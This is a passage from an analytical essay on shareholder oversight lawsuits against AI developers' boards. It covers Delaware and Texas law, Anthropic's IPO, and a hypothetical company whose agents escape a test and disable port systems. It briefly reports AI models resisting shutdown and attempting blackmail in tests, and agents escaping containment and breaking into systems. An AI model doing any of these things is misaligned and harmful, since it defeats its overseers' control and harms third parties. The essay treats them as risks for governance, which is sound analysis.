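Texas lets shareholders combine their holdings to reach the ownership threshold. But *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*, a note from Deminor, which funds shareholder lawsuits, quotes pension officials who thought that probably only Musk could meet it. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor, writes in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that such a high threshold is deliberate at a company whose chief executive is so often a defendant in these suits.

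A federal judge in Texas has already enforced a share-ownership threshold like this one. Sidley's *Texas Corporate Litigation Reforms Take Hold* describes how Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned 100 shares of Southwest Airlines, sued its directors for ending free checked bags. He needed about 17 million shares to bring the suit, so in March 2026 the judge dismissed it without deciding whether the directors had done anything wrong.

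Texas also frees directors from liability unless a shareholder shows fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers, or a knowing violation of law. Directors who knowingly let engineers break a safety statute might still be liable, but a shareholder with enough shares would have to bring the case.

### Who owned shares, and when

Section 327 of Delaware's corporation law requires a shareholder who brings a derivative suit to have owned shares at the time of the wrong, unless the shareholder later inherited them or received them in a similar way. The rule stops people from buying shares to sue over a past wrong. Shareholders must usually also keep their shares while the case continues, which is why Massey's shareholders lost their claims when their company merged.

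Many of Anthropic's shareholders are new. Goel reported in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* that the company planned to sell 825 million shares and begin trading on November 19, 2026. Anyone who first bought shares that day would struggle to sue over the directors' response to the breaches that began in April, or over their February decision to drop the company's pledge to pause.

However, the rule applies only to the directors' wrong, so a shareholder can use evidence of what they knew from before he bought his shares. If Anthropic's directors ignore a safety report in March 2027, someone who bought shares in November 2026 can sue over that decision and quote Dario Amodei's 25 percent estimate from 2025.

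Suppose instead that the directors ignored a report in August 2026 and have done nothing since. The new shareholder would argue that the wrong was still going on when he bought his shares. Delaware judges recognise continuing wrongs only sparingly, because otherwise almost any old failure would support a new lawsuit. He would have a stronger case if he could identify a board meeting after his purchase at which the directors had another chance to act.

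Employees and early investors who already owned shares could challenge earlier decisions, but investors who held only convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, could not. Delaware courts held in *Harff v. Kerkorian* in the 1970s that such an investor is not a shareholder for this purpose until the notes convert. Anthropic raised some of its money through such notes. OpenAI has not gone public, so only its existing shareholders could sue its directors.

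The person who takes over a bankrupt company's claims can sue without having owned shares. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery let oversight claims proceed against two former directors and two former officers of Teligent, a drug maker. In *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call*, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2025) call the case a rare direct action by the administrator of a bankruptcy plan. The law firm Jenner & Block explains that the claims against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer survived because both were responsible for complying with drug regulations and allegedly hid known problems from the board. The judge dismissed the claims against the chief financial officer, who did not have that responsibility.

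### Disqualifying half the board

Delaware's current test for demand futility comes from *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*, a 2021 Delaware Supreme Court ruling. Facebook's board had approved a plan in 2016 to issue non-voting shares so that Mark Zuckerberg could give away much of his stock and still control the company. Shareholders sued to stop it. Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial, but the dispute had cost the company roughly $90 million, mostly in fees for the shareholders' lawyers. A pension fund then sued the directors to recover that money for Facebook.

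The justices asked three questions about each director, which Laster later used in the Walmart case: whether the director personally profited from the alleged misconduct, whether the director is likely to be liable for it, and whether the director has ties to someone who profited or is likely to be liable. For the complaint to survive, the answer to at least one question must be yes for at least half of the directors in office when the shareholder sues. Carelessness does not count toward likely liability if an exculpation clause protects the director.

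The pension fund could not disqualify enough of Facebook's nine directors. It challenged Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, among others, arguing that he favoured founders' control of their companies and that Netflix did business with Facebook. The justices did not think that either fact would prevent him from deciding fairly whether to sue Zuckerberg. Hastings is now Anthropic's lead independent director, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so a shareholder of Anthropic may also have trouble disqualifying him.

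### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's seven founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) adds that if the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split in proportion to everyone else's. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to protect its mission, elects most of the directors and can remove them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees cannot fire Amodei themselves, but they can choose directors who might.

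A shareholder might argue that no director would dare to sue Amodei while he and the other founders hold so many votes, but a similar argument failed in *Beam v. Stewart* (2004). A shareholder wanted to sue Martha Stewart for damaging her company by allegedly trading another company's shares on inside information. Stewart controlled about 94 percent of the company's votes and was friendly with several directors, but the Delaware Supreme Court still held that the shareholder should have first asked the board to sue. Most directors owe their seats to whoever has the votes, so if that disqualified them, almost no director of a controlled company could be independent.

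The trust weakens the shareholder's argument further. Judges ask whether a director is too close to someone who may be liable, and the trustees would not be defendants. A director the trustees chose has no obvious reason to protect Amodei unless the trustees depend on him. A shareholder could point out that the company picked the first trustees and the original rules required them to consult the chief executive about new ones. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust, describe both features in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and the company's president, also sits on the committee that nominates directors. These facts suggest that the founders have influence, but they do not show that any particular director feels indebted to them.

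A personal debt would be much better evidence. In the Blue Bell case, Strine decided that director W. J. Rankin could not fairly consider suing the chief executive, Paul Kruse. Rankin owed his career to the Kruse family, which had also led a fundraising campaign for a college building named after him. An Anthropic shareholder would need something comparable, such as a director whose own firm could not survive without Anthropic's business.

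He might have more success showing that the directors themselves could be liable, and he needs four of the seven. If Amodei faced a serious risk of liability, his sister would also count toward the four, because judges do not expect people to sue their siblings. Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell sit on the board's safety and risk committee, so they are more likely than most directors to see a serious safety report. If the shareholder had evidence that both had read one and knowingly let a violation continue, those two and the Amodeis would make four. Committee membership alone would not be enough, as the Souths found in the Hecla case.

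OpenAI's structure leads to much the same conclusion. The non-profit foundation appoints every director of the operating company. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whose criticism Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, says that Sam Altman selected the current board. Even if Fried is right, a Delaware judge would want to know what ties each director to Altman today.

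Founder control weakens one reason judges give for deferring to boards. Chandler and Glasscock thought that weighing business risks was a job for the directors shareholders elect. Jarvis (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* that Anthropic warned investors they may find it difficult to replace its directors. But Delaware judges require proof of bad faith at controlled companies too, and Anthropic's new shareholders knew about the arrangement when they bought their shares.

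### A loss to the company

An oversight claim needs a loss to the company, such as fines, damages or lost customers. If an escaped agent caused no harm, there would be little to recover.

Safety failures can be expensive. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. An Oklahoma pension fund suing Alphabet's directors over privacy violations cites more than $2 billion in costs from actions by state attorneys general, according to Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026). But a shareholder would also have to connect the loss to what the directors neglected. If they neglected test security, for example, a fine for mishandling customers' data would not help prove that this neglect cost the company anything.

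Losses outside the company do not count, even when the shareholder bears them. James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, sued Meta's directors for pursuing profit in ways that he said damaged society and the other companies in investors' portfolios. Laster rejected his argument in 2024 because directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company (ABC News, *Judge dismisses Meta shareholder lawsuit claiming that directors' obligations extend beyond company*). If an accident cost an AI developer $2 billion and reduced the value of other companies' stock by $500 billion, a shareholder could seek only the $2 billion on the developer's behalf.

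### What public benefit status changes

McRitchie sued an ordinary corporation, but Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and its stated mission. Anthropic's mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Public benefit status does very little to help a shareholder prove bad faith, even though a board that neglects safety might seem to be betraying that mission.

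Delaware's statute says that if directors have no conflict of interest, failing to strike the right balance is not bad faith for the purposes of exculpation, unless the company's charter says otherwise. A board that honestly and lawfully put a launch ahead of further tests would therefore be safe from damages, even if it gave the public's interests too little weight. Members of the public cannot enforce the balancing duty at all. At a listed company, only shareholders who together own 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue to enforce it. At $78 a share, the top of Anthropic's initial price range, they would need:

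$2,000,000 ÷ $78 ≈ 25,600 shares

That minimum does not apply to an ordinary oversight claim, which someone with a single share can bring.

Public benefit status mostly helps cautious directors. Anthropic warned investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, so a shareholder would struggle to challenge a costly pause. The status also prevents incautious directors from claiming that their duty to shareholders forced them to race.

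### An accident at Marlow AI

An invented company, Marlow AI, shows how these rules might work together. No court has decided a case like this, so every ruling described here is a prediction.

Marlow is an ordinary Delaware corporation, large enough for California's SB 53 to apply, with an exculpation clause in its charter. It has seven directors, including the chief executive. On March 2, 2027, he tells a conference that there is a 25 percent chance of AI going "really badly". On October 4, agents escape from one of Marlow's tests and disable the booking systems of four container ports for nine days. Marlow pays $1.9 billion to settle the resulting claims and loses customers who would have brought in $600 million in profit:

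$1.9 billion + $0.6 billion = $2.5 billion

A shareholder who has owned 1,000 shares since 2026 sues the directors in February 2028.

#### With only the estimate

Suppose the shareholder quotes the chief executive's remark, describes the accident, and argues that the directors must have known what might happen. The judge would almost certainly dismiss the case. The shareholder owned shares at the right time, and the company suffered a large loss. But as in the Citigroup case, he has shown only that the directors knew of a danger, not that they knew of anything wrong inside Marlow. He has not shown that any of the seven directors faces a substantial likelihood of liability, so he should have asked the board to sue.

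He might do better by claiming that Marlow had no system for reporting safety problems to the board. He would first need to inspect the company's records, the usual source of such facts. If two years of minutes contained no discussion of safety and no committee was responsible for it, his case would resemble the one against Blue Bell's directors and could survive. The chief executive's estimate would then be some evidence that people at Marlow knew safety was central to the business.

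#### With a memo that the board ignored

Now suppose the records contain a memo from the head of security to the board, dated May 10, 2027. Marlow promised in its published safety framework to run its hacking agents only on machines without internet access. The head of security reports that engineers skipped this precaution in twelve tests, and that agents reached outside servers in two of them. She notes that SB 53 requires Marlow to follow its framework. Disconnecting the machines would cost $40 million and delay the next model by six weeks. According to the June 17 minutes, the directors "noted" her memo and kept the launch date. In October, the agents escaped from a machine that engineers had still not disconnected.

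This complaint would probably survive. The memo describes the same weakness that caused the accident, and it reached the directors, much like the papers in the Clovis case. It also describes a continuing breach of the law, so under the Massey opinion the directors would find it hard to defend their decision as a business risk. If they said they thought the framework allowed exceptions, a judge would be unlikely to accept that before hearing testimony, unless the wording clearly supported them.

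The most uncertain question is whether the directors knowingly let the violations continue or thought that managers were dealing with them. If the memo had ended with a plan for engineers to disconnect the machines by July, the case would be much more like the one Duke Energy's directors won. The judge might then dismiss the complaint, even if nobody ever disconnected the machines.

The shareholder also has to count directors. Suppose five of the seven attended the June meeting and the other two joined in September. Five is more than half, so he would not have to ask the board to sue before suing himself, although the judge would probably dismiss the claims against the two newcomers. But if two of the five had resigned and Marlow had replaced them before he sued, only three directors would face a serious risk of liability, one short of a majority. The five could still have acted in bad faith,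 but a board with a new majority would decide whether to sue them.

Even if the complaint survived, the two new directors could form a special committee, investigate the claims, and ask the judge to dismiss the suit, as the Delaware Supreme Court allowed in *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981). The judge would examine their independence and their reasons before deciding.

#### With minutes of a real response

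Suppose instead that the directors discussed the memo for two hours on June 17. They stopped the tests, approved the $40 million, delayed the launch by six weeks, and asked for a report. On July 29 managers told them that engineers had disconnected every machine and that an outside firm had checked ten of the twelve. The board let the tests resume. One of the two unchecked machines had a second internet connection that everybody had missed, and the agents escaped through it in October.

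The judge would very probably dismiss this complaint. Marlow broke California law in the twelve earlier tests, and the board should perhaps have waited for the last two checks. But the directors tried to correct the violation and had reason to believe they had succeeded. McDonald's directors won even though their response was less successful. As Matera argues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, judges are supposed to examine how directors made their decisions, not whether the technology was good.

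A recent case against Boeing's directors also suggests that a notorious accident is not enough to sustain a weak complaint. Shareholders sued again after a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Zurn, who had let the earlier Boeing case proceed and has since joined the Delaware Supreme Court, dismissed the new one on August 13, 2026 (Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*). *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) concludes that bad faith remains difficult to plead even after events that make headlines.

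The result at Marlow would depend on the July report. If managers had told the directors that engineers had disconnected only four machines, and the board had let all the tests resume anyway, the shareholder would again have evidence that the directors knowingly let a violation continue.

The chief executive's 25 percent estimate appears in all three complaints and would probably not change the result of any of them.

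| Element | Only the estimate | Ignored memo | Real response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owned shares at the time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss to Marlow | Yes, $2.5 billion | Yes, $2.5 billion | Yes, $2.5 billion |
| Specific red flag | No | Yes | Yes |
| Breach of law | None identified | Yes, and it continued | Yes, but the board tried to end it |
| Bad faith | No | Probably, for five directors | No |
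| Demand futility | No | Probably, five of seven | No |
| Predicted ruling | Dismissed | Probably survives | Very probably dismissed |

If Marlow were a Texas company with SpaceX's bylaws, the shareholder would lose even with the ignored memo, because 1,000 shares would be far below the 3 percent needed to sue. If the same thing happened at Anthropic, someone who bought shares in November 2026 could sue, because the June 2027 decision came after the purchase. The founders' 50.1 percent of the vote would not protect the directors if at least half of the directors had read the memo and knowingly let the violations continue.

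## Does the exposure silence executives or strengthen oversight?

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). A company that believes this can have its executives say less about the risks, or it can strengthen its oversight of them.

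A company can respond to this exposure by saying less. A lawyer who has heard a plaintiff quote an interview in court will advise the next chief executive to decline interviews and engineers to raise concerns by phone instead of email. Axios expects general counsels to push hard for this approach, which it calls "the rational legal move".

A company can also respond to the exposure by doing more about the danger. A chief executive who goes quiet today is still exposed over the estimates newspapers printed last year. His board's easiest protection is a record of having acted, since directors who respond in good faith usually win. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* advises companies to document their risk controls because jurors may treat even unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable.

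A company could easily strengthen oversight and silence executives at the same time, by holding longer safety meetings but writing shorter memos. That would be bad because directors get most of their information from written reports.

### Do companies say less after a lawsuit?

No shareholder has yet brought an oversight suit over an AI disaster, so there is no direct evidence of how executives behave after such a suit. The closest evidence comes from accounting research on earnings forecasts, the voluntary predictions companies give investors about future profits.

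Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, followed companies through 827 class actions from 1996 to 2005 over what they had told investors. The companies became less likely to issue a forecast or hold a conference call about earnings. When they did forecast, they looked less far ahead and gave wider ranges, or no figures at all. Their forecasts were as accurate as before, so they had apparently become more reluctant to share what they knew rather than worse at predicting. Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of ‘shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior’*, suggested that one reason is that managers of these companies see firsthand how plaintiffs use their earlier statements to try to prove wrongdoing.

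A later study, *Does litigation change managers’ beliefs* (Billings et al., 2021), separated good news from bad. It compared 630 companies that faced a total of 654 suits from 2001 to 2015 with similar companies that had not been sued. Here too, the total number of forecasts fell, but the sued companies cut back and delayed their good news while giving bad news more often and earlier. The increase in bad news was concentrated among companies whose lawsuits attracted more press attention, which is not what we would expect if publicity frightened managers into silence.

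Investors' complaints probably explain this. In 43 percent of the suits they said the company had given no warning, and in 57 percent that its warnings were inadequate. Rogers, Van Buskirk and Zechman (2011), in *Disclosure Tone and Shareholder Litigation*, also found that plaintiffs target a company's more optimistic statements. A manager who has been through such a case learns to warn more and boast less. Billings et al. have the more convincing account, because they measured directly whether each forecast was good or bad news, while Rogers and Van Buskirk had to infer it.

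This is only partly reassuring about AI. Robinson, Skinner and Wang distinguish between managers who disclose more because they fear a lawsuit over an omission and managers who disclose less because they fear a lawsuit over a statement that turns out to be wrong. An AI executive also has to worry about a warning that turns out to be right, because the plaintiff in an oversight case would use it as proof that the executive knew of the risk. A warning that protects Anthropic against its investors' securities claims could therefore help a shareholder who sues its directors.

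### What happened when lawsuits became harder

Another way to test the silence prediction is to look at what companies did when the law gave them more protection. In 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which created a safe harbour for forecasts. A company that labels a prediction as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings can usually avoid liability to investors if the prediction turns out to be wrong. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, found that technology and drug companies issued more forecasts in the following year. (Billings et al. cite this study as finding a reduction, which is a mistake.)

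The benefit may not have lasted. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015), companies that disclosed more after the Act had higher litigation costs, and the Act "may have had a chilling effect" on disclosure. The researchers cautioned that they had measured only one consequence of disclosing more.

Other changes in the law had the opposite effect from the change in the 2001 study, apparently because managers who felt safer from lawsuits saw less need to issue warnings. Houston and colleagues studied a federal appeals court ruling that made investors' suits harder to bring. According to Billings et al., managers then issued fewer bad-news forecasts but about as many good-news ones. The American Accounting Association describes similar research on a later decision that gave more protection to companies whose shares trade partly abroad. In that research, the companies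 with the most foreign trading cut their forecasts most.

These studies all concern investors' claims over disclosure. Only one other group of studies concerns derivative suits, such as oversight claims. Between 1989 and 2005, twenty-three American states passed universal demand laws, which require shareholders to ask the board to sue before they file a derivative suit themselves, even if asking would be pointless. Delaware has no such law.

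Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies disclosed more after these laws gave them more protection from derivative suits. They issued more earnings forecasts, filed more voluntary reports about events, and wrote longer discussions of their results. The increase came mainly from companies that had been at greater risk of such suits. On its face, this is the best statistical support for the prediction that exposure to lawsuits silences executives.

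The claim that fear of derivative suits keeps executives quiet is unproven, however. *The need to validate exogenous shocks* (Donelson, Kettell and colleagues, 2022) found that universal demand laws had no meaningful effect on the number of derivative suits between 1996 and 2015. Bourveau and his co-authors could reply that the laws made managers feel safer even though the number of suits barely changed. But managers who felt safer should have disclosed more, and the paper found no evidence that the laws changed voluntary disclosure.

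### When doctors apologise

Doctors face a similar problem: a surgeon may be right to admit a mistake to a patient, but the patient's lawyer can quote her. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have passed apology laws, which stop lawyers from using some apologies as evidence. Many of these laws cover only expressions of sympathy, so they protect a surgeon who says she is sorry the patient is in pain, but not one who says she cut the wrong artery.

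McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, used a malpractice insurer's records to study eight years of claims against 90 percent of the country's doctors in one specialty. Apology laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment among doctors who did not regularly operate, but made no substantial difference among surgeons. The researchers suggest that an apology may reveal a mistake the patient would never have noticed. The patient cannot use the apology in court, but can look for other evidence. An earlier study by Ho and Liu (2011), *Does Sorry Work?*, however, found that the laws led to quicker settlements and to smaller payments for the most serious injuries.

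The University of Michigan's hospitals went further than apologising and began to investigate errors, admit them to patients, and offer compensation. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) reported that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters, and new claims of all kinds fell from 7.03 to 4.52. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may have caused only part of the decline.

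None of these studies measured how often doctors apologised, so they cannot show whether legal protection made doctors more open. They do suggest that a rule that only keeps a company's warnings out of court would not help the company much. A chief executive's interview could still lead a shareholder to demand the board's minutes, and the shareholder may then no longer need the interview as evidence.

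### What Google and Meta kept off the record

The clearest examples of companies going quiet involve internal messages rather than public speech. In 2008, while Google faced several legal investigations, its managers told employees to think before writing about sensitive subjects and set internal chats to disappear by default. The company also trained staff to "communicate with care", and some employees copied lawyers into messages, hoping to keep them confidential. Judge Amit Mehta (2024) ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far it went to avoid leaving a paper trail.

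In a separate antitrust case brought by the games company Epic, Judge James Donato let the jury assume that the chats lost under the policy would have hurt Google's case. The jury found against Google in December 2023.

Meta's case is closer to AI safety because it involves research into harm. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked company studies of how Instagram affected teenagers. After the leak, Meta's lawyers began to screen and sometimes change research into children's safety in virtual reality, according to current and former employees cited by The Washington Post in September 2025. The employees said lawyers had advised researchers to write vaguely or to route sensitive work through the legal department. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that division since 2022. A month after the report, Judge Yvonne Williams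 of the District of Columbia's Superior Court ruled that Meta could not keep some of its lawyers' advice confidential. She had seen evidence that they told researchers to remove or block findings to limit the company's liability.

Google was worried mainly about antitrust cases and Meta about claims over children's safety, so neither example shows what fear of an oversight suit would do. But both companies develop advanced AI, and their lawyers could reuse the same approach. An engineer who has learned to avoid the words "unsafe" and "violation" may write a report that no director would recognise as a warning. The company would still look candid to outsiders because its chief executive could keep talking about catastrophe at conferences.

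Delaware law gives boards one reason to continue documenting their work, because keeping proper minutes makes it more likely that their emails stay private. Since March 2025, a shareholder who inspects a company's records before suing can usually see only formal documents, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. If the company has no minutes, however, a judge can order it to produce other records instead, which may include emails.

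### Anthropic's prospectus and its leaders' essays

A company's warnings can differ greatly depending on who is liable for them. In September 2026, Amodei warned in his own name that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News sets that warning beside the company's prospectus, published six weeks later. The prospectus says that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", but gives no date and doesn't mention the internet.

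Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in the filing. He also thinks it understates how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety, because it wants credit for its mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Chakravorti writes that the filing includes most of the harms, but only as risks to Anthropic, so a reader learns little about how its products could harm everyone else.

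Some of this caution comes from how lawyers write prospectuses, which would probably be more guarded than essays even if nobody had ever brought an oversight claim.

The law limits how far lawyers can soften a prospectus, however. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for describing security problems as something that might happen when Google had already found one. The same problem could arise with Anthropic's passage about models that resist shutdown or try something like blackmail. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic presented this as a concern about future systems, but NDTV Profit says the company reported seeing such behaviour in tests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* notes that a Claude model had attempted blackmail in a test by May 2025. If the company had mentioned only the future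 possibility, its attempt to avoid one legal risk would have created another.

Anthropic told investors that it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It also warned them that its executives' statements had drawn criticism from influential politicians and might lead to investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. These political consequences were much more immediate than a shareholder's suit. President Trump had dismissed the executives' fears as "a hoax", as Tom's Hardware reports, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called them a "distraction".

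The timing of Amodei's essay also counts against the prediction that fear of lawsuits would silence executives. American securities law limits what a company may say to promote its shares before an offering, so lawyers usually advise executives to say very little in the preceding months. Semafor reported on September 10, 2026, that lawyers were already working on Anthropic's listing. Amodei published his essay two days later, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed him within hours.

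Executives may keep issuing warnings partly because of their employees. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic told investors that staff who joined for its safety mission could lose trust in management if they thought it was falling short. Semafor had made the same point in a parody warning that employees might leave if the company stopped them from scaring everyone. If an AI developer's executives went too quiet on legal advice, the company could lose the people who find faults in its models.

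The executives' openness in September may not last. The nonprofits sued in November and quoted the executives against them in the complaint, so any effect of those quotations on what executives say would appear only later. Public statements also cannot show whether internal reports have become vaguer.

### Does liability change what boards do?

Roy Shapira, the law professor who wants oversight duties to reach beyond legal compliance, has made the best case that lawsuits improve boards even when nobody wins at trial. In *A New Caremark Era* (2021), he stresses that shareholders now often inspect company records before they sue. Their complaints can then detail what directors asked and failed to ask, and newspapers repeat those details. Directors who care about their reputations therefore have a reason to behave well even if they never expect to pay damages. The Boeing case fits this argument,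 because most people would never have heard about the five minutes set aside for the legal memo if shareholders had not obtained the agenda.

Jennifer Arlen, of New York University, argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that a company that looks harder for wrongdoing will prevent some of it, but will also find more evidence that can help the authorities punish the company. If the added risk of punishment is large enough, the company is better off not looking. Arlen was writing about crime by employees, but the same logic applies to testing AI models. A developer that runs 1,000 tests for deceptive behaviour may find twenty examples that a plaintiff can quote, while one that runs ten may find none.

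Delaware's rules partly correct for this, because a board that makes no effort to learn about a central danger is exposed to a reporting-system claim. Arlen's later *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark* (2023) is more hopeful for a similar reason. Once directors have to inform themselves about serious misconduct, managers find it harder to control how the company responds.

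Donald Langevoort, of Georgetown University, questioned whether more monitoring leads to better behaviour. In *Monitoring* (2002), he warned that heavy-handed controls can make employees feel distrusted, and that some will respond by doing only what the rules require. An AI company relies heavily on researchers volunteering bad news. If every report of odd behaviour starts a legal review, some researchers may decide that what they saw isn't worth reporting.

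These arguments rest mostly on theory and individual cases. The statistical evidence again comes from universal demand laws. *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?* (Agrawal, Adhikari and Sharma, 2025) found that after the laws passed, executives and directors made more profitable trades in their own companies' shares and sold more before bad earnings news. This suggests the threat of derivative suits had restrained them. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* found that companies also spent more on research and produced more valuable patents after the laws passed, which suggests that derivative suits discourage useful risks as well as selfish ones. An AI company's shareholders might regret that effect, although people worried about extinction might welcome it.

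Both results depend on the laws having made derivative suits less of a threat, an assumption Donelson's team challenged. Neither study measured whether directors supervised safety, and trading shares before bad news is easier to deter than inattention at a board meeting.

Boards may also produce paperwork instead of oversight. Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that internal compliance programmes are often window dressing, because courts and regulators reward companies for having them but cannot tell whether they work. Delaware's standard is open to this abuse because judges ask whether directors tried to oversee the company. A board could pay a consultant $200,000 for a report on its test security, then put off the $40 million repair the report recommends. If the minutes recorded that managers were working on the problem, the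 directors would be in much the same position as Duke Energy's board.

### Who pays

Directors very rarely pay damages themselves. In *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) found only thirteen cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies paid out of their own pockets.

Insurance is the main reason. Delaware does not let a company reimburse directors for what they pay to settle a derivative suit, because that money goes to the company, which would just be handing it back. But the company can buy insurance that covers these settlements. The policies exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but usually only after a final judgment, so directors who settle before trial stay covered. Insurers paid the $237.5 million that settled the case over Boeing's two crashes.

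Baker and Griffith (2010) interviewed people throughout the industry for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* and found that directors' insurers do very little to inspect their customers' safety controls. An insurer that expects to pay for disasters has reason to inspect them, as a fire insurer inspects sprinklers. Because the insurer pays and demands little in return, directors can regard an oversight suit as an unpleasant and time-consuming embarrassment rather than a threat to their savings.

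Directors could lose their insurance cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers wanted to exclude AI from business policies, and that one of them, W. R. Berkley, had drafted an exclusion for directors' cover. Directors of an AI developer who lost their cover would have much stronger reasons to demand good controls, or to resign. Anthropic's warning that insurers may be unable to cover an AI catastrophe concerns the company's liability, not its directors'. According to CBS News, Anthropic doubts whether insurers have the money or the "expertise" for such policies, which suggests that they would not yet be very good at inspecting AI developers.

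### Other explanations for the new controls

AI companies added many safety measures in 2026, but fear of shareholder suits probably prompted few of them. SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory in California, and the summer pauses and the September promises to admit outside evaluators came after the agents' break-ins. None of these steps followed an oversight suit.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the measure that most resembles ordinary corporate oversight. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. Large public companies already have all three for their accounts, because Congress required them after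 the Enron scandal. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

Ignoring the accord would not break the law, so a shareholder would have the same difficulty that SolarWinds' shareholders had with voluntary cybersecurity guidance. The accord could still help shareholders indirectly, because an auditor who tells the committee that engineers are skipping a safety test has given its directors a specific warning. If the auditor does the job properly, a company that signed the accord to satisfy the White House would have made its directors easier to sue.

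Customers may matter more than either the accord or the courts. According to NDTV Profit, two unnamed customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many large clients have no long-term contract. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that puts the year's revenue at $4.6 billion. A quarter of that is:

0.25 × $4.6 billion = $1.15 billion

If a safety failure drove both customers away, Anthropic would have lost about five times as much in a year as Boeing's insurers paid to settle. The loss would also have been immediate, whereas a derivative suit takes years. But customers punish failures that they can see and that affect them. A bank might leave after an agent leaked its data, but it has little reason to care whether an unreleased model escaped from a test and harmed someone else.

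A statute can require a report and a frightened customer can demand one, but neither makes the directors read it and decide what to do. Oversight liability puts pressure on directors to do both, so if it changes anything at AI companies, it will probably change how boards handle the reports they receive.

### Four ways to protect candour

Congress or a state could create a safe harbour that stops plaintiffs from using a good-faith public warning about AI risk to prove that the speaker knew of the danger. The 1995 Act covers only certain investors' claims under federal securities law, so it gives no protection in a Delaware oversight case, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. A new safe harbour might reassure executives, but it would also protect one who warned the public about escaping agents and then threw away a report that his company's agents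 had escaped. His warning is most useful as evidence in that situation. General estimates of the risk of catastrophe need little protection because they prove so little.

A privilege for internal safety reviews would go further and keep the reviews themselves out of court. A 2005 federal law gives hospitals such a privilege for the analyses of medical errors that they send to approved safety organisations. Under a related arrangement, pilots have been able since 1976 to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation that a pilot has promptly reported. An AI engineer with similar protection might describe a failed test much more frankly.

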